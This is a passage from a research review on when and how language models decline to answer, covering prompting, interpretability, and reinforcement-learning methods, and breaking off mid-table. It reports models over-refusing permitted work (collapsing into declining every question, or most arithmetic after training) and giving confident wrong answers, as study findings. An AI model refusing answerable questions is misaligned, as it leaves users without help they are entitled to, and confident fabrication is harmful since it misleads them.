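They also report that I-CALM improves the quality of abstention by 28.7% over the strongest alternative, which ranks answers by stated confidence and gives as many of the top ones as I-CALM does. Their measure is the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. The 28.7% averages changes of −8% for GPT-5 mini, +16% for Gemini and +78% for Llama. For GPT-5 mini, an outside program that applied a threshold to the stated confidence did slightly better than the model did by deciding for itself.

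GPT-5 mini apparently does not work out from the announced scores when an answer is worth giving. Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, which raises the confidence needed to justify answering from 70% to above 99%. The model withheld 47% of its wrong answers, compared with 48% before. When they instead raised the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40, even a correct answer was worth less than abstaining. The model withheld more of its wrong answers (78%), but still gave about two thirds of the answers it would have got right. Mentioning a reward for declining seems to nudge the model to decline, somewhat more strongly when the reward is larger.

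Unexpectedly, GPT-5 mini answered only 25% of the questions when the prompt did not ask for its confidence, compared with 56% when it did. It was also worse at choosing which questions to decline. Having to rate each answer may have kept it from withholding good answers along with bad ones. The full prompt gave the best abstention quality in 14 of the 15 combinations of models and question sets, compared with versions that left out the principles or the reward for abstaining.

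### Does confidence drive the decision?

These experiments show what models do after an instruction, but a model could decline for reasons unrelated to its confidence. It might have learned to answer "I don't know" to certain topics or phrasings. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, designed a four-phase experiment at Google DeepMind to distinguish between these explanations. They took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions from the opening section, and gave each four options: the right answer, a similar wrong one, a dissimilar one and an unrelated one.

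1. The model chose one of the four options and could not abstain. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to its choice, rescaled for calibration on 1,000 other questions. They also asked it separately to rate its confidence.
2. The model saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt said that some questions might have no correct option and that it was better to be safe than sorry. In fact every question had one.
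3. The researchers changed the activations of one model, Gemma 3 27B, to see whether higher or lower confidence changes how often it abstains.
4. They told the model to abstain whenever its confidence was below a given threshold, and varied the threshold from 0 to 100%.

In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence from the first phase, measured before it had the option to abstain, best predicted which ones. The researchers compared confidence with three other predictors: how hard the question was on average over 20 runs, the topic and wording of the question, and how easily a Wikipedia search found text resembling the question. On a common scale, the effect of confidence was 0.99, about ten times that of any other predictor. At about 77% confidence, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer, and 10 points more confidence made it about 12 points less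 likely to abstain.

The comparison with retrievable facts is weaker than it looks, because the search found nothing for 32% of the questions, which got a score of zero, and because it measures what is on Wikipedia, which may differ a lot from what the model can recall. The comparison with difficulty is more informative, since it suggests that the model was responding to its confidence at the time and had not just learned which questions are hard.

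GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer them all, and 69.1% of those it chose to answer when it could decline. Right answers fell from 637 to 300 and wrong ones from 363 to 134, so it lost about three right answers for every two errors it avoided. Its choices followed its confidence only loosely. Its token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better, with an AUROC of 0.90 on the calibration questions, so a program that accepted the 43% of answers with the highest probability should have done considerably better.

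The third phase tested whether confidence affects abstention. The researchers took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence. They subtracted the average activations of the low-confidence group from those of the high-confidence group to get a direction in the model's internal state. They then added or subtracted this direction while Gemma worked on 500 other questions. The abstention rate was 28.2% without intervention, fell to 7.0% when they added the direction most strongly, and rose to 66.5% when they subtracted it most strongly. About two thirds of the effect came from a shift of probability from the abstain option to the real answers, and a quarter from a change in how readily Gemma abstained at a given level of confidence.

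This is good evidence that something like confidence controls abstention. But the researchers chose the two groups by the margin between the model's best answer and the abstain option, so the direction partly encodes the tendency to abstain, and some of the effect may come from changing that tendency directly. When Gemma went from answering a third of the questions to answering nearly all of them, its accuracy on those it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, so the direction affects how many questions the model declines much more than which ones.

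The fourth phase is closest to what an operator would want to do. GPT-4o abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, and the threshold affected abstention about as much as the model's own confidence did. But the model did not switch from abstaining to answering at the stated number. When its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a stated threshold of 46%. By the same fitted line, an operator who wants the model to switch at 75% confidence would have to set the stated threshold to about 37%. The relation differs between models, so the operator would have to measure it on questions with known answers, as with any other threshold.

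The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. They also left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions in the second phase. These choices make sense for studying how abstention works once it occurs, but they make models look more likely to follow the instruction than they are. The tests covered only multiple-choice questions with one-token answers and no reasoning.

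### Confidence that the answer is right, or readiness to give it?

In all four models, the confidence rating helped to predict abstention even after Kumaran and colleagues controlled for the token probabilities. This is odd, because the ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the probabilities did.

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. The models later saw their answers again and decided whether to show each one to a user or say "I don't know". The confidence ratings predicted these decisions better than they predicted whether the answers were right, with an AUROC that was higher by 0.16 on average. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

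This gap could also arise if the rating were an honest estimate of being right. If a model declines whenever its rating is below some cut-off, the rating predicts the decision perfectly but correctness only roughly. So Kumaran removed the part of the rating that token probabilities could account for. In the four models that answered without reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). The rating seems to partly reflect a readiness to stand by the answer that has little to do with whether the answer is correct.

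The test uses token probabilities as a proxy for the model's evidence. This is reasonable for models that answer immediately, but less so for reasoning models, whose stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons.

Kumaran also examined Gemma 4 31B's internal activations just after it had answered, before it had seen any mention of abstaining. A probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later abstain, but its AUROC for predicting whether the answer was correct was only 0.66. The decision was more or less settled by that point. Across all the models and question sets, decisions to abstain were only moderately useful, with abstention rates 3 to 26 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The difference was 38 to 49 points in I-CALM, though on different questions.

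Stated confidence also predicts a model's behaviour less well outside this kind of task. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that models often placed bets that contradicted their stated confidence, and failed to use a search tool when their confidence was low. When users objected, models defended some low-confidence answers and gave up some high-confidence ones. A model that declines to answer at the right times in a quiz may therefore still fail to search when it should as an agent.

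### A familiar name and an unknown fact

Part of the decision to decline seems to depend on whether the model recognises a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues studied this in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), using Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They analysed the models with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate features. They asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and called a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong.

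Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, whatever type of thing was named. For example, a known-name feature responds to "Michael Jordan", and its unknown-name counterpart responds to "Michael Joordan". When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature in the 2-billion-parameter chat model, the model declined nearly all of 100 questions, and it also declined to answer about a famous player. Strengthening the known-name feature had a smaller effect on refusals, but it could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

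*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead to a "can't answer" response are active by default, and features for known names switch them off. When a name is invented, the "can't answer" features stay active, so the model declines.

A model can recognise a name without being able to recall a particular fact about the person. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that other people had written. Recognising his name probably switched off its default of declining to answer, and since it couldn't recall a paper of his, it gave a plausible title from the same field. The three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai would fit this pattern, though nobody has traced that case. An instruction to decline when unsure may not help here if the model's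 confidence comes from recognising the name.

Ferrando and colleagues left out names for which the model knew only one of the tested facts. Those names are close to the cases where this error should be most common, so the clear separation between known and unknown names probably overstates how well the mechanism works in general.

### A correction that comes too late

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, study which parts of a model push it towards answering and which towards declining. Just before the model writes its first word, they compare the score of the most likely token that would begin an answer with that of the most likely token that would begin a phrase such as "I don't know". If the first score is higher, the model leans towards answering. This lean matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

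The tests covered ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using questions with no definite answer and questions whose supplied text might lack the answer. The difference between the scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81. The models still leaned towards answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

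A model's final scores are sums of contributions from its components, so the researchers could look for the components that matter most. They attached an adjustable gate to each one and trained the gates to widen the difference between answerable and unanswerable questions, once with pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to close it. They counted a component as part of the circuit if its gate resisted the pressure, as happened for about 5% of components in a typical model. Components that favour answering tend to be in earlier layers. Those that favour declining tend to be in later layers, and they often fail to outweigh the contributions towards answering that have already built up.

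The answering components also have a stronger effect than the declining ones. When Nguyen and colleagues amplified the answering components tenfold, the models almost stopped declining answerable questions. Amplifying the declining components even a thousandfold did not stop the models from answering unanswerable questions.

This finding seems to conflict with the one from Claude, where declining is the default and recognition switches it off. Here the model first leans towards answering. The studies used different models, methods and questions, so each finding may hold for the cases studied. Nguyen and colleagues also leave out wrong answers to answerable questions, such as those a model gives when it recognises a name but can't recall the fact asked for.

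The researchers then trained a small classifier on the contributions of the circuit's components. The classifier chose correctly between answering and declining in 81% of cases, compared with 69% for the model's own lean. It wrongly declined 13% of answerable questions, compared with 32% for the model's lean. The models therefore contained information about when to decline that they did not fully use. Extracting it this way requires access to the model's internals and a set of labelled questions, while prompting requires neither.

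## How are models trained to say that they do not know?

Models told to answer only when sure often decline too much or too little, even when their internal states separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Training changes the weights, so it could teach a model to use that information. In supervised training, developers show the model example questions with the responses it should give, including some that say "I don't know". In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and a program scores them.

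### Teaching by example

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, can make hallucination worse. If the examples contain facts that the model never learned, it learns to produce an answer whether or not it knows the answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in Llama 3.1 8B after fine-tuning on CRAG, a set of factual questions designed for testing retrieval systems. On new CRAG questions given without documents, wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 71.1%, right answers fell from 40.1% to 28.9%, and the model stopped declining altogether.

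Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, proposed an early remedy that later papers still use as a baseline. It takes three steps:

1. The model answers every training question once.
2. A program compares each answer with the correct one and sorts the questions into those the model got right and those it got wrong.
3. The model trains on the correct answers, followed by "I am sure" for the first group and "I am unsure" for the second.

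In a variant used in most later comparisons, the target for the second group is "I don't know". Zhang and colleagues measured how well the trained models' confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. On MMLU, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 68.9, compared with 51.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. But on another set, with subjects left out of training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.6, lower than the 78.1 it scored after ordinary fine-tuning.

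The labels describe only one model. A question that a small model fails is labeled "unsure", but a larger model may know the answer, and training the larger model on that label would teach it to withhold something it knows. Labels made for the larger model would teach the smaller one to answer questions when it doesn't know the answer. Every new model therefore needs its own labels, and even these go out of date as the model trains. Wei and colleagues added such labels to their own reinforcement learning method and got slightly worse results. They think this is because the labels were fixed in advance.

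A model trained to say "I don't know" can also start declining questions unrelated to its training data. Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG questions using the "I don't know" variant, then tested it on grade-school arithmetic. The model had solved 83.0% of the problems before this training. Afterwards it solved 2.4% and declined 91.3%. Careless labelling doesn't explain the change, because they had labelled a question as unknown only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong.

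### Borderline questions

Models answer many questions correctly on some attempts but not on others. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) reports how often Llama 3.2 3B answered school science questions correctly in five attempts. The model was right every time on 41% of the questions, some of the time on 45%, and never on 14%. R-Tuning labels a question after a single attempt, so a question that the model gets right three times in five has a 40% chance of being labeled "unsure". Similar questions then get opposite labels, and the model learns to decline many that it could usually answer.

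One remedy is to leave borderline questions out of the training data. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) train a probe on the model's activations to predict whether the model will answer a question correctly. The probe draws a flat boundary between known and unknown questions, and a question's distance from it indicates how clear the case is. On the tenth of questions nearest the boundary, the probe did little better than chance (AUROC below 0.6). An and colleagues discard the three quarters of questions nearest the boundary and fine-tune the model on the rest. The target is the correct answer for questions on the known side and "I don't know" for those on the unknown side.

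An and colleagues score models from 0 to 100 on a combination of answering what the original model knew and declining what it did not. On TriviaQA, Qwen3 8B scored 77.6 with this method and 75.0 with R-Tuning. Training on only the quarter of questions nearest the boundary gave 73.2, which supports the idea that borderline questions are the harmful ones. But a simpler filter scored 76.2 by keeping only questions that the model answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none, so nearly half of the gain over R-Tuning can be achieved without a probe. They also varied the share of known questions in the training set and found that the numbers of right and wrong answers rose and fell together. They conclude that this kind of fine-tuning can't remove both hallucination and over-refusal.

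*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* keeps all the questions but weights them differently in training. A question the model answers correctly in all five attempts gets full weight, and one it never answers correctly gets a sixth of that. Only the questions it never answers correctly have a marker for "I don't know" after the correct answer. The trained model therefore always gives an answer and sometimes adds the marker, which an operator can treat as an abstention.

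This greatly reduced over-refusal. On the science questions, the model put the marker on 3.7% of its right answers, compared with 44.4% under R-Tuning. The stricter labels account for most of the improvement, because the figure was 8.0% with equal weights. Total accuracy was 62.6%, about the same as after ordinary fine-tuning. However, the published rates imply that the model marked far fewer of its wrong answers. The table gives percentages of all the science questions.

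| Method | Right, no marker | Right, marker | Wrong, no marker | Wrong, marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 35.9 | 28.7 | 9.3 | 26.1 |
| Weighted training | 60.3 | 2.3 | 29.0 | 8.4 |

If a marker counts as an abstention, the new method, weighted training, scores 31 at λ = 1, compared with 27 for R-Tuning. At λ = 3, weighted training scores −27 and R-Tuning scores 8, so weighted training mainly makes the model answer more often instead of abstaining.

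### Rewarding "I don't know"

In reinforcement learning, nobody has to label the questions in advance. The model writes a group of responses to each question, a judge (often another language model) gives each a reward, and training makes the better ones more likely. The most common method here is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each response with the others in its group:

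advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Developers usually reward only right answers, so "I don't know" gets the same reward as a wrong answer. Wei and colleagues propose a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the scoring rule from the opening section with λ = 1. Suppose a group of four responses has one right answer, two wrong answers and one "I don't know".

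| Response | Two-way reward | Advantage | Three-way reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +1 | +1.73 | +1 | +1.51 |
| Wrong (each of two) | −1 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.30 |

With the two-way reward, training discourages abstentions as strongly as errors. If the group contains no right answer, all rewards are equal and every advantage is zero, so abstaining gains nothing. Training can therefore make abstentions less likely but never more likely, and in practice they soon disappear. With the three-way reward, abstaining has a positive advantage whenever the group contains more wrong answers than right ones, which corresponds to a threshold of one half.

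Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG and tested them on CRAG and three other sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. These are the average percentages for Llama 3.1 8B. The model abstained on the remaining questions.

| Method | Right, no documents | Wrong, no documents | Right, documents | Wrong, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 32.1 | 53.1 | 37.7 | 54.1 |
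| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 40.1 | 48.8 |
| Two-way reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 52.2 | 47.7 |
| Three-way reward (TruthRL) | 31.0 | 20.5 | 44.4 | 18.8 |

Without documents, the three-way reward removed more than half of the wrong answers but reduced right answers by about one per 100 questions. With documents, it also raised the number of right answers, although the model trained on the two-way reward gave about 8 more per 100 questions than the model trained on the three-way reward. Results were less favourable for Qwen2.5 7B, whose right answers without documents fell from 22.7% to 18.6%. At λ = 3, the trained Llama model would still score below zero in both settings, so an operator for whom errors are this serious would do better to have the model decline every question.

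Such an operator should train with different rewards. Wei and colleagues tried rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining on CRAG with documents and report that 0 works best. But they measured success as right answers minus wrong ones, which is what a reward of 0 trains for. With a reward of 0.5, answering scores better than abstaining only when the model is right more than 75% of the time, which is also the threshold for λ = 3. Scored at λ = 3, their results come to about +3 for the model trained with a reward of 0.5, −2 for 0 and −23 for −0.5.

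### Setting the price of an error

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) introduce Reinforced Hesitation, a training method that sets the reward for a wrong answer to −λ. Developers can choose λ to suit their application. The researchers first tried only stating the penalty in the prompt, but eleven leading models abstained on fewer than 1% of questions in most cases, even when the stated penalty was 100.

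They then trained Qwen3 1.7B on puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. At λ = 0, about 15% of answers were wrong. At λ = 1, this fell to 3% or less, and the model declined about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones. They also trained Qwen3.5 4B on competition mathematics. Raising λ from 0 to 1 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25%, and 87.6% of answers were still right. At λ = 10, only 2.75% were wrong, but the model declined 34% of the problems. Both are reasoning tasks, so the results don't show how well the method works for remembered facts.

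Mohamadi and colleagues tried training one model to adjust to whatever λ the prompt gives, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the range of λ, compared with 34 points for separately trained models. The separate models can be used in sequence, starting with the one that abstains most and moving to one that abstains less only if the first declines to answer. On the mathematics problems, this got 90.0% right with an average of 1.6 queries, whereas a majority vote over 16 answers from the λ = 0 model got 91.1%.

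High penalties made training unstable. The λ = 10 model was declining 97% of the easy puzzles after 80 training steps, but only about 10% by step 300. The λ = 20 model ended up declining everything.

### When a model learns to decline everything

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the same failure at λ = 1 and called it the "abstention trap". They trained Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Early in training, the model gets many questions wrong, and many groups therefore contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In these groups, abstaining always has a positive advantage, so the model abstains more and has fewer chances to find a right answer. Once all the responses in a group are abstentions, every advantage is zero and the model stops learning from that question. When each training step used only 64 questions, the model soon declined all of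 them.

KARL's reward depends on whether any response in the group is right. If at least one is right, wrong answers and abstentions both get −1. If none is right, abstaining gets +1. In the first stage of training, half of the questions instead use a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for everything else, so that groups without a right answer don't push the model towards abstaining. In the second stage, all questions use the group-dependent reward.

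| Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions | Right (%) | Declined (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8 | 56.8 | 18.4 |
| Three-way reward | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |

KARL gives more right answers than the three-way reward but also more wrong ones. It scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 1.5 times the credit for a right one. For Qwen2.5 7B on the same questions, the three-way reward scores higher even at λ = 1, though Gao and colleagues rank KARL well ahead by a measure that gives more credit for answering. KARL's design makes frequent answering likely, because one correct guess in a group is enough for training to penalize every abstention in that group.

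Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, adjust the incentive more gradually. They take p̂, the share of right answers among the attempts in a group, and add 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention. The adjustment is +1 if all attempts fail, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. They first tried adding it to the reward, but a higher reward for abstaining raises the group mean, which weakens the signal from a rare right answer to a hard question. That version lost 0.76 points of accuracy. The final version was better than the three-way reward at detecting questions it should decline on 17 of 31 test sets, and its accuracy was almost the same. This is a small gain from a single training run. TIAR also does nothing to prevent the trap, since it pushes harder towards abstention in the same groups that Gao and colleagues blame. Training lasted only 20 steps, so a slow collapse might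 not have shown.

### Why the model does not recover

Developers usually add a penalty, called the KL anchor, for moving too far from the original model. It is supposed to prevent such drift, but Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain why it fails here in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*.

Let P be the probability that the model answers a question, and let v be the same quantity on a scale with no upper or lower limit, v = ln(P / (1 − P)). Let v₀ be its value before training, q the probability that an answer is right, and β the strength of the anchor. In the simplest case, training changes v in proportion to

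P(1 − P) × [(1 + λ)q − λ − β(v − v₀)].

The first part of the bracket, (1 + λ)q − λ, is the expected score for answering. It pushes v up if q is above the threshold of Chow's rule and down if q is below it. The last part is the anchor, which pulls v back towards v₀. The factor P(1 − P) multiplies both, and it falls from 0.25 when P is 0.5 to about 0.0001 when P is 0.0001. So as a model approaches never answering, the effects of both the reward that could train it to answer again and the anchor that should pull it back shrink towards zero.

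If every question had its own v, the model would still end up close to Chow's rule. But a model uses many of the same weights to decide whether to answer each question, so if it fails most of them, training it to decline those also lowers v for the ones it knows. Che and colleagues show that, in the class of models they analyse, collapse requires three conditions: answering everything loses points on average, the same mechanism decides whether to answer each question, and abstaining is one of the actions that training rewards. During collapse, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so a developer who watches only the reward will see steady improvement.

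They tested this on Qwen2.5 1.5B with trivia questions. The training set contained questions that the model mostly got right and questions that it mostly got wrong, with enough of the second kind that answering everything would lose points. The model's first token had to be one of two, meaning "answer" or "refuse", so the researchers could measure P exactly. They tracked P on 500 separate questions that the model could answer. Within ten training steps, the median fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs. The model still had the knowledge, since it got 94–97% of these questions right when forced to answer.

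A control run removed the reward signal from the questions that the model mostly failed and changed nothing else. The median stayed at 1.000, which is strong evidence that the failed questions lowered the results on the others. By the end of the collapsed runs, the training signal from the reward was zero and that from the anchor was less than a billionth, whereas the reward signal in the control was 108. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. It stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps, longer than most developers would wait, and then recovered to a median of 1.0 but a mean of only 0.65.

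GRPO adds another problem. Suppose that a group has eight responses, seven of them abstentions and one a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1, the wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65. With a penalty of 9 it is also −2.65, because the formula divides by a standard deviation that is now nine times as large. A right answer in its place would get +2.65. Once a model rarely answers, training behaves as if λ were 1, whatever value the developer chose, and the threshold moves to one half. (Reinforced Hesitation uses a version of GRPO that leaves out the division, so this doesn't affect it.)

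### Why TruthRL did not collapse

TruthRL uses λ = 1, so the distortion from GRPO has no effect there. Che and colleagues also note that collapse requires a training set on which answering everything loses points, which may not be true of selected questions or questions with documents. The published figures mostly fit this. Before training, Llama got 48.8% of CRAG questions right and 43.5% wrong when it had documents, so answering earned slightly more points than it lost. On Natural Questions, where Gao and colleagues saw collapse at the same λ, it got 38.7% right and 55.3% wrong. CRAG without documents fits less clearly. Llama got 40.1% right and 44.5% wrong, so answering lost slightly more points than it earned, but TruthRL still worked, perhaps because training only weakly favoured declining.

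*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit the same condition, though its test set had only about 100 questions. The researchers trained two small models on medical exam questions, with +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and varying rewards for abstaining. The weaker model got 46.8% right when it had to answer, for an average score of −0.06. It declined 7% of the questions when the reward for abstaining was −0.25, 78% when it was 0, just above the average score for answering, and all of them when it was 0.3. The stronger model averaged 0.35 by answering, and it declined only 41% even with a reward of 0.3.

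Jha and colleagues also saw the opposite failure on open-ended mathematics problems, where the weaker model never learned to decline because it said "I don't know" so rarely that training had almost no abstentions to reward. When they used R-Tuning to teach it to abstain before this training, it declined 96% of the problems at a reward of 0.

### Training a confidence report instead

Che and colleagues propose to take abstention out of training altogether. The model must answer every question and report a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its reward is

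2 × (1 if right, 0 if wrong) + 1 − (outcome − c)²,

where the outcome is also 1 or 0. The squared term is the Brier score, which is smallest on average when c equals the true probability of being right. A wrong answer earns 0.19 if the model reports 0.9 and 0.96 if it reports 0.2. The operator chooses a threshold only when the system is in use, and can change it without retraining. Because the model always gives a report, no factor like P(1 − P) can silence the signal that corrects it.

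The reward for being right is also needed. With the confidence term alone, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence earns 0.79 points on average, but it could earn a full point by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. Doubling the reward for a right answer removes this incentive.

In three runs on the same mixture of questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage rose from 0.47 to between 0.78 and 0.81, and its accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.69. In one run with the 7-billion-parameter model, coverage reached 0.98 and accuracy 0.94. The smaller model's coverage is still low for questions that it gets right more than nine times in ten. Che and colleagues attribute this to how they measured confidence, which was with a simple probe on the model's activations, not from anything the model wrote. The distinction matters because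 stated confidence partly reflects a readiness to stand by an answer, as the previous section described. Their experiments also cover only short questions and one family of models. The forced choice of first token is simpler than ordinary writing, where a model can reason first and decline later.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already trained a model to write its confidence in words. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the same squared term. The model's average reward is highest when it gives the answer most likely to be right and reports its true probability p of being right. That average is p². Che and colleagues prefer a larger reward for right answers because p² is almost flat near zero, so a model that fails nearly every question gains little reward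 by improving slightly.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions that require facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the examples. The calibration error was 0.37 with a right-or-wrong reward and 0.03 with RLCR, while accuracy was almost the same (63.0% and 62.1%). On six other question sets, the calibration errors were 0.46 and 0.21.

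RLCR also improved discrimination. On the two-paragraph questions, its AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.50 for the confidence stated by the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards. That model's token probabilities scored higher, at 0.72, but fell to 0.60 on the six other sets, where RLCR scored 0.68. So RLCR's main advantage is that its discrimination drops less on unfamiliar questions.

Mohamadi and colleagues compared Reinforced Hesitation with a model trained in the style of RLCR on their mathematics problems. The two did equally well when errors carried no penalty, and Reinforced Hesitation scored higher when they did, especially when the penalty was high. Training abstention directly can therefore work better than applying a threshold to a confidence report. But their model got almost 89% of the problems right, so answering everything would gain points at any penalty λ below about 7.8,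 and the conditions for collapse were mostly absent. No such comparison exists for questions the model mostly gets wrong, where a confidence report is probably safer.

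## How can a system tell whether a supplied text contains the answer?

When a question comes with a document, a system can check whether the document contains the answer as well as whether the model knows it. This problem arose before chatbots, in reading comprehension tests where a program gets a paragraph and a question and has to mark the words that answer the question. The best-known test, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), at first contained only questions that the paragraph answered. A program could therefore do well by picking the words that seemed most related to the question, without checking that they answered it.

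For a second version, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, added 53,775 questions that the paragraphs do not answer. Crowdworkers wrote them to look like the answerable ones. Each question had to be on the paragraph's topic, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, a paragraph on the Endangered Species Act mentions "a 1937 treaty prohibiting the hunting of right and gray whales" and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the name of the 1937 treaty, which the paragraph doesn't give, but a careless reader might answer "Bald Eagle Protection Act".

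The programs of the time estimated the probability that a question had no answer and abstained when that probability was above a threshold. The best one scored 66.3 out of 100, compared with 89.5 for people and 48.9 for a program that always declines. The same design had scored 85.8 on the first version of the test. When programs or people wrongly answered an unanswerable question, they gave exactly the planted answer about half the time.

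### On topic, sufficient, or in support of an answer

A system can check whether a text is on the topic of the question, whether it contains enough information to settle the question, and whether it entails (supports) a particular answer. The whale treaty paragraph shows how these checks can give different results.

| Question | On topic? | Sufficient? | Proposed answer | Entailed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
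| What did the 1937 treaty prohibit? | Yes | Yes | Hunting right and gray whales | Yes |
| What did the 1937 treaty prohibit? | Yes | Yes | Hunting bald eagles | No |
| What was the name of the 1937 treaty? | Yes | No | Bald Eagle Protection Act | No |
| What is the capital of France? | No | No | Paris | No |

A text that entails an answer is sufficient, but a sufficient text may not entail the answer someone has in mind. If a misprint changed 1940 to 1941, the paragraph would still be sufficient to answer when the Bald Eagle Protection Act became law, but that answer would be false. None of the three checks tests whether the text is true.

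A system can check sufficiency before the model answers, because this check needs only the question and the text. Checking entailment requires an answer, so the system has to wait until the model gives one, unless the correct answer is already known.

Text on the right topic that lacks the answer is the hard case, because it still contains the cues that a shortcut relies on, such as the names in the question and a candidate answer of the right type. Rajpurkar and colleagues also made unanswerable questions automatically, by pairing existing questions with other paragraphs from the same article that shared words with them. The best program scored 83.0 with the automatic questions and 67.6 with the crowdworkers' questions. When a search system fails to find the answer, it usually produces the hard case, because it selects text that resembles the question.

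### Similarity scores and trained graders

The easiest signal to get is the score the search system already computes. The system may count the words the question and the document share, or turn each into a list of numbers and measure how close the lists are. Either way, the score measures resemblance, so the treaty paragraph would probably score about as high for the question it can't answer as for the one it can.

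A trained grader can do better. Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, trained a small language model, T5-large with 0.77 billion parameters, to read a question together with one document and give a score between −1 and 1. (The method is often shortened to CRAG, but it has nothing to do with the question set of that name.) The system grades each of about ten documents and compares the scores with two thresholds, which are 0.59 and −0.99 for PopQA:

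1. If at least one document is above the upper threshold, the system keeps the documents, splits them into strips of a few sentences and drops the strips that score badly.
2. If all documents are below the lower threshold, it discards them and searches the web.
3. In all other cases, it uses both the trimmed documents and a web search.

The system never abstains. When a document is poor, it looks further, which makes sense if it has another source to search. On PopQA, it raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 50.5% to 54.9%. Most of the gain came from trimming, without which accuracy fell to 49.8%. When Yan and colleagues removed the option of discarding all the documents and sent those questions to the third case, accuracy fell only to 54.4%.

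The grader judged retrieval quality correctly in 84.3% of cases, compared with 58.0–64.7% for ChatGPT. The comparison favours the grader because it was trained on PopQA labels and tested on PopQA. PopQA gives the Wikipedia page for each question's subject, and Yan and colleagues used text from that page as the positive training examples. A passage about the right subject would therefore count as good even if it didn't contain the answer.

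*Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yalavarthi, 2026) measured how much each word contributed to the document grader's score in nine cases and found that the score depended mostly on whether the names matched. Nine cases are few, but the larger results are consistent with the grader relying on names. For questions about someone's religion, the grader most often accepted the documents, yet the system answered only 5% of the 40 questions correctly. A page about the right person passes even if it never mentions religion. The grader also transferred poorly to science questions, which rarely name a person, and put 88.3% of them in the uncertain middle group.

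Yalavarthi's figures also show how well the grader would work for deciding when to abstain. The experiment used Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, and the 1,385 PopQA questions about the least-known subjects.

| Grader's verdict | Questions | Right (%) |
|---|---|---|
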